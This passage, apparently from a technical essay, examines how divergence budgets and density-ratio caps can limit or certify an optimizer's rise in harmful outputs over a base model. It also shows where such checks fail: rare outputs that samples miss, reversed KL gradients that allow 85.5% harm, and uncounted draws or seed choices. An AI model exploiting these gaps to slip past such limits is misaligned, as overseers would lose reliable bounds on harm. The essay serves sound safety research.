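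Quantilal control is little help for a language model. If the state is the text so far, the number of states grows exponentially with length, and only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so a cap on visits to states is the same as a cap on whole texts. The method has an advantage when many histories lead to the same state and the harm depends only on the state.

### Why intermediate orders give tighter totals

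Adding worst cases can also greatly overstate the risk. Differential privacy researchers faced this problem because each answer from a database can reveal a little about the people in it, and these leaks add up. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) proposed tracking the total leakage with Rényi divergences of orders between 1 and infinity.

Van Erven and Harremoës prove that when steps are independent, the Rényi divergence of the whole sequence, at any order, equals the sum of the divergences of the steps. Mironov shows that when steps can depend on earlier ones, the sum still gives an upper bound. If the divergence of order α at each step is within some limit after every possible history, the divergence of the whole sequence is at most the sum of those limits.

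The gain arises because the intermediate divergences are small when each step changes the distribution only slightly. If every density ratio at a step lies between e^−ε and e^ε, the divergence of order α is at most αε²/2, a bound that Mironov credits to Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke. For small ε, this bound is much less than the worst case of ε unless α is large.

Suppose an optimizer makes 100 choices, and each option becomes more or less likely by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. Suppose also that a joint harm has a base rate of one in a million. The table gives the total divergence and the resulting limit on harm at several orders.

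| Divergence tracked | Limit on the total over 100 choices | Limit on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.5 nats | 5.1% |
| Order 2 | 1 nat | 0.16% |
| Order 5 | 2.5 nats | 0.012% |
| Order 10 | 5 nats | 0.036% |
| Max-divergence | 10 nats | 2.2% |

All five limits hold for the same optimizer, and the smallest, at order 5, is almost 200 times lower than the limit from adding the worst cases. The worst case of 10 nats occurs only if the optimizer makes the chosen option more likely by the full 10.5% at all 100 steps. In most sequences, it made some of the chosen options less likely. KL has the smallest total but gives the loosest limit on harm, as it does for a single decision.

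The best order depends on the base rate and the number of steps. Mironov recommends keeping a running total for each of several orders and choosing among them at the end. In his example, a fixed list of 13 orders gave almost the same limits as the best possible order.

This method doesn't help quantilizers, because they discard options completely, which violates the lower limit on the density ratio. A clean cut-off also has the same divergence at every order, so twenty choices at q = 0.1 add up to 46 nats whichever order the engineer tracks. The method works better with gentle selection, which achieves less per choice. If each of the 100 choices is between a better and a worse option, a 10.5% increase could raise the chance of the better one from 47.5% to 52.5%, or about five more good choices in total.

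## Can divergence be measured and certified?

A budget is only useful if someone can tell whether an optimizer has stayed within it. An estimate of divergence from samples may be too high or too low, whereas a certificate is an upper limit that holds always, or with a stated confidence. Developers can estimate KL divergence fairly well when they can read a model's log-probabilities, but samples alone can't certify it. The engineer with the verified pool can still get a certificate by restricting how the optimizer chooses.

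### Estimating KL from log-probabilities

Developers can't compute KL divergence by summing over every possible text, so they sample outputs from the selected distribution Q and average the log density ratio. This plain Monte Carlo estimate is correct on average. But many outputs have negative log ratios, so an estimate from few samples can be negative, even though the true KL divergence never is.

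Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared this estimate with two alternatives. If w is P(x)/Q(x), the inverse of the density ratio, the three estimates from a single output are

k1 = −ln w

k2 = (ln w)²/2

k3 = w − 1 − ln w.

The plain estimate is k1. The other two are never negative, so they vary less when the distributions are close. Schulman tested all three on pairs of normal distributions. The table gives the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate as a multiple of the true divergence. The last column applies the formulas to the running example, in which the optimizer keeps the top thousandth and the true divergence is 6.91 nats.

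| Estimate | Spread at 0.005 nats | Spread at 0.5 nats | Average error at 0.5 nats | Top-thousandth cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 20 | 2 | none | 6.91 nats |
| k2 | 1.42 | 1.73 | 25% too high | 23.9 nats |
| k3 | 1.42 | 1.7 | none | 5.91 nats |

When the divergence is 0.005 nats, estimating it with a standard error of 10% takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and 200 with k3. For the clean cut-off, however, k1 gives the exact divergence from a single sample, while k3 is about a nat too low. The average of k3 is correct only if w averages 1 under Q, which requires Q to produce everything that P does, and the cut-off discards most of P.

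A related problem appears when Q rarely produces outputs that are common under the base distribution. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) trained a GPT-2 model to write positive movie reviews and measured a divergence of 6.76 nats from the original model over 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, the plain estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The trained model occasionally wrote a negative review that the original was far more likely to write, which made w enormous. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low average to numerical errors in computing w.

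Their own estimator uses Rao–Blackwellization, a standard technique that replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. The plain estimate uses only the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for the chosen token. The new estimator computes the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each token and adds these values along the text. It needs no extra runs of either model, is never negative, and provably varies no more than the plain estimate. In the experiment it cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, so the same precision takes about half as many samples.

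The gain carried over to training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each estimator, and the new estimator produced 76% of those with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence.

### A good estimate can give the wrong gradient

To penalize divergence during training, developers need its gradient, which is how the divergence changes when the model's parameters change slightly. Many use software to differentiate k1, k2 or k3 on a batch of samples. But changing the parameters alters both the log ratio of each output and how often the model produces that output, and differentiating a fixed batch accounts only for the change in the log ratios.

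In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) worked out what differentiating each estimator gives. Differentiating k1 gives zero on average, so the penalty adds only noise. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(P‖Q). Differentiating k2 gives the right gradient, even though k2 itself is biased. They note that such errors may occur in two open-source training libraries and in published pseudocode for GRPO, a popular method for training models to reason.

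The reversal matters for safety because KL(P‖Q) barely rises when a rare output becomes common. With the flawed scorer from earlier, which gives harmful outputs 1 and harmless ones 0, a KL penalty with β at 0.145 kept the probability of harm at 0.1%. If the same β multiplies the reversed divergence, the optimal distribution has a harm probability of 1 − β, or 85.5%. A developer could reverse the divergence by mistake even while monitoring a perfectly accurate estimate of k3.

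Long texts add another error. Each token affects which tokens follow, and therefore their divergence, but adding up separate gradients for each token leaves out this effect. Tang and Munos avoid both errors by multiplying the log ratio of the whole text, treated as a constant, by the gradient of the text's log-probability.

Training software also often reuses samples from a slightly older version of the model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that none of the setups it examines gives an unbiased gradient when samples are reused this way. Amini and colleagues describe a common estimate in PPO libraries that measures the older version's log ratio to the base. It leaves out the divergence between the current version and the older one, so it can't be used to measure the total divergence from the base.

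### What samples can't rule out

Suppose an optimizer copies the base distribution, except that one time in 10,000 it returns a particular string whose base log-probability is −1,000 nats. This string adds only 0.1 nats to the KL divergence. About nine in ten batches of 1,000 samples don't contain it, and the plain KL estimate from those batches is practically zero. Yet the string is about 10^430 times as likely under the optimizer as under the base, and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 982 nats.

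Rao–Blackwellization helps little here. It would capture a slightly raised probability for the string's first token, but most of the divergence comes from later tokens, which enter the estimate only if a sample has already started the string.

The missing KL divergence can also be large. If the string's base log-probability were −1 million nats, as it might be for a very long run of random characters, the string would add about 100 nats to the KL, and 1,000 samples would miss it just as often. No number of clean samples gives an upper limit on KL unless something else limits how improbable an output can be under the base distribution.

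Samples can still support a limit on harm. Every harmful output has a density ratio either above 1,000 or not, so

Q(harm) ≤ 1,000 × P(harm) + Q(density ratio above 1,000).

Suppose the engineer draws 3,000 outputs from the finished optimizer and none has a density ratio above 1,000. By the rule for clean samples, the last term is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, so the probability of harm in the running example is at most 0.2%. She needs each output's probability under both distributions, but she doesn't have to recognize harm. The result limits only how often harm occurs, since an output too rare to appear in the sample could still do unlimited damage.

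McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, studied the opposite task of proving that a divergence is large. They showed that if a lower bound on KL(Q‖P) must hold with high confidence for all distributions, it can't reliably exceed ln N when P is known only through N samples, even if Q is known exactly.

The proof mixes a 1/N share of Q into P. No output is then more than N times as likely under Q as under the mixture, so the divergence of Q from the mixture is at most ln N. At least a quarter of the time, N samples from the mixture all come from P, which makes them indistinguishable from samples of P alone. A method that is rarely wrong about the mixture must therefore also give at most ln N for P.

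An auditor who can sample from the base but can't read its probabilities would thus need about a million samples to prove a divergence of 13.82 nats, the amount needed to make a one-in-a-million harm certain. A lower bound can prove only that an optimizer exceeded its divergence budget. Certifying that it stayed within budget requires an upper bound, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the case against certifying one rests on examples like the rare string. The theorem also doesn't apply to an auditor who can read the probabilities under both distributions.

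### When nobody can compute the probabilities

Some generators produce outputs without giving their probabilities. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many steps. At each step it estimates the direction in which the image's log-density rises, not the density itself. *CPR* (2024), a method for avoiding copies of protected images, averages two models' estimates of this direction to limit KL divergence from a safe model. Its guarantee holds for exact directions, but neural networks only approximate them.

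Language models that reason privately before answering pose a similar difficulty, because an answer's probability is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. Variational methods avoid the sum by using a guess about the hidden steps, or latent variables, to compute a lower bound on the answer's log-probability. Whether this gives an upper or a lower bound on KL depends on which log-probability it replaces, the model's or the base distribution's.

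Another approach trains a classifier to tell outputs of Q from outputs of P. If it trains on equal numbers of each, a perfect classifier's log-odds equal the log density ratio. An imperfect one still gives a lower bound through the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for any bounded function f of the output:

KL(Q‖P) ≥ E_Q[f] − ln E_P[e^f].

| Method | What it gives for KL(Q‖P), apart from sampling error |
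|---|---|
| Variational lower bound in place of ln P(x) | upper bound |
| Variational lower bound in place of ln Q(x) | lower bound |
| Variational lower bounds in place of both | neither |
| Classifier's log-odds in the Donsker–Varadhan formula | lower bound |
| Average of the classifier's log-odds under Q | neither |

Sampling error can be severe for classifiers. McAllester and Stratos consider a function that equals some number F on every sampled output of Q and zero on every sampled output of P. The formula then estimates the divergence as F, however large F is, because the samples of P contain none of the rare outputs that should bring the estimate down. They also found an error in a published proof that a neural network version of this method needs only a moderate number of samples.

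### From whole trajectories to outputs

Limiting the divergence of everything a system does is often easier than limiting the divergence of its final output. By the data-processing inequality, processing two distributions in the same way cannot increase the Rényi divergence between them. An answer is part of a longer record that includes the reasoning, so a limit on the record's divergence also applies to the answer's. A cap on probability ratios carries over too, so if no record is more than 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, no answer is either.

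The resulting limit can be loose. If training makes a model reason in French instead of English, the divergence of the full record could be hundreds of nats, even if the distribution of its answers stays the same.

An agent's trajectory also includes responses from websites, databases and other tools, whose probabilities are unknown, but the log density ratio can be computed without them. A trajectory's probability is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. The environment's probabilities are the same under Q and P, so they cancel, and the log density ratio is the sum of the agent's own log ratios. A limit on this sum also applies to whatever the trajectory leads to, such as the files left on a server.

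Wahi notes that the environment and the available actions have to stay fixed for this kind of comparison. If the optimized agent gets a tool that the base never had and uses it, the KL divergence is infinite.

The effect of a prompt is harder to limit in advance, because even a short edit can change a model's behavior substantially. Developers with access to log-probabilities can measure the change afterwards by scoring the same outputs under the old and new prompts.

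Data processing also gives lower bounds. If a developer reads the probabilities of only some tokens and groups the rest as "other", the divergence between the grouped distributions never exceeds the true divergence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train What You Deploy*, use this to certify lower and upper bounds on total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. The true value is at least the grouped value, and exceeds it by at most the smaller of the two probabilities of "other". If "other" has a probability of 1% under one model and 2% under the second, the grouped value is too low by at most one percentage point.

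No such certificate exists for KL, because one of the models could assign an arbitrarily low probability to a token within "other". Li and colleagues also allow for small errors in the log-probabilities, since the software that generates text and the software that trains the model don't compute exactly the same values.

Li and colleagues tested the method on two coding agents, with a total variation budget of 0.5 for a whole session, and about 90% of sessions stayed within it. They treat this result as a diagnostic, because the guarantee requires almost every possible session to meet the budget. The budget would also be far too loose for the engineer, since it allows the probability of harm to rise by up to 50 percentage points and she can tolerate a rise of only about 0.1 points. The method measures divergence from the version of the model that generated the training data, not from the original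 base.

### Certification by construction

An engineer can bound divergence without measuring it by using best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n returns one of n draws from the base distribution, so no output becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the base. The bound holds for diffusion models and agents with tools as well as language models, because it doesn't require computing any output's probability. The draws don't have to be independent, as long as each one follows the base distribution.

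The cap also holds for any way of choosing among the draws. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a separate KL bound for a softened version that chooses a draw at random, favoring higher scores. The cap of n applies to that version without a new proof, because it also returns one of the n draws. For the same reason, the engineer can try several scorers on the same 1,000 draws before choosing one output, and the cap stays at 1,000.

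Rejection sampling draws from the base and accepts each output x with probability a(x). If A is the share of draws accepted, the density ratio of an accepted output is a(x)/A. Since a(x) is at most 1, the ratio is at most 1/A, which is also the average number of draws needed to get one accepted output. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) proves the simplest case, in which a(x) is always 0 or 1, as in the threshold rule. If the engineer doesn't know A, stopping after n draws again caps the ratio at n.

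A developer may want a smoother distribution than a cut-off produces, such as the one that is best under a KL penalty. The method in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) caps its density ratio at M, spreads the removed probability over the other outputs, with more going to those furthest below the cap, and then uses approximate rejection sampling. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a limit of 8M ln(4/δ) + 1 draws for a sampler of this kind, where δ is the allowed error. For a cap of 1,000 and an error of 0.01%, the limit is about 85,000 draws, while the simple threshold rule needs 1,000 on average.

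A quantilizer built from samples has an exact cap as well. Suppose the engineer draws 10,000 outputs, ranks them by score and returns one of the top ten at random. Each draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of being returned, so no output is more than 1,000 times (10,000/10) as likely as under the base distribution. On average the result ranks 0.055% of the way down from the top, compared with 0.05% for an ideal quantilizer and 0.1% for the best of 1,000. If she instead takes the best of the ten, the method becomes best-of-10,000 and the cap rises to 10,000.

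These methods all draw from the base. If the candidates come from an optimized model instead, a filter has to read probabilities again, as in the copyright method of Vyas and colleagues. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use one to keep a chatbot on its topic. The chatbot proposes up to T answers, and the filter accepts the first whose log density ratio to a small "guide" model, trained only on text about the topic, is at most k bits per token. For an answer y of N tokens, they prove that

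probability of y ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y),

where G(y) is its probability under the guide. The guide never reads the user's prompt, so the bound holds even for prompts written to break the chatbot. It works best for specific off-topic answers that the guide makes extremely improbable. Even with k at 1 bit, a 50-token answer could be 2^50 times as likely as under the guide, which is no protection against a one-in-a-million harm.

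Rescaling can also loosen a cap. If the capped probabilities in the method of Prinster and colleagues add up to one half, rescaling doubles them, so a nominal cap of 1,000 becomes a real cap of up to 2,000.

### What the engineer still has to trust

The sampler has to draw from the same base distribution whose rate of harm was measured. Changing the model version, the system prompt or the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) changes that distribution. So does letting the generator read its earlier attempts before it makes the next one. If the optimizer can choose the sampler's random seed, every seed it considers counts as a draw.

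The count has to include every draw that could have affected the choice. If twenty colleagues each run best-of-1,000 and release only the best of their twenty results, the cap is 20,000 and the limit on harm is 2%. If the procedure returns nothing and is restarted, the earlier draws count too. Someone who receives only the final output can't check the count, so the certificate depends on complete records of the sampling.

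The engineer also has to trust her estimate of the base rate of harm. For an agent with tools, that rate must include harm done during a run, since a run she later rejects may already have deleted a file or sent a message. The limit of 1,000 times the base rate then covers the rejected runs too, because it bounds the chance that any of the 1,000 runs does harm.
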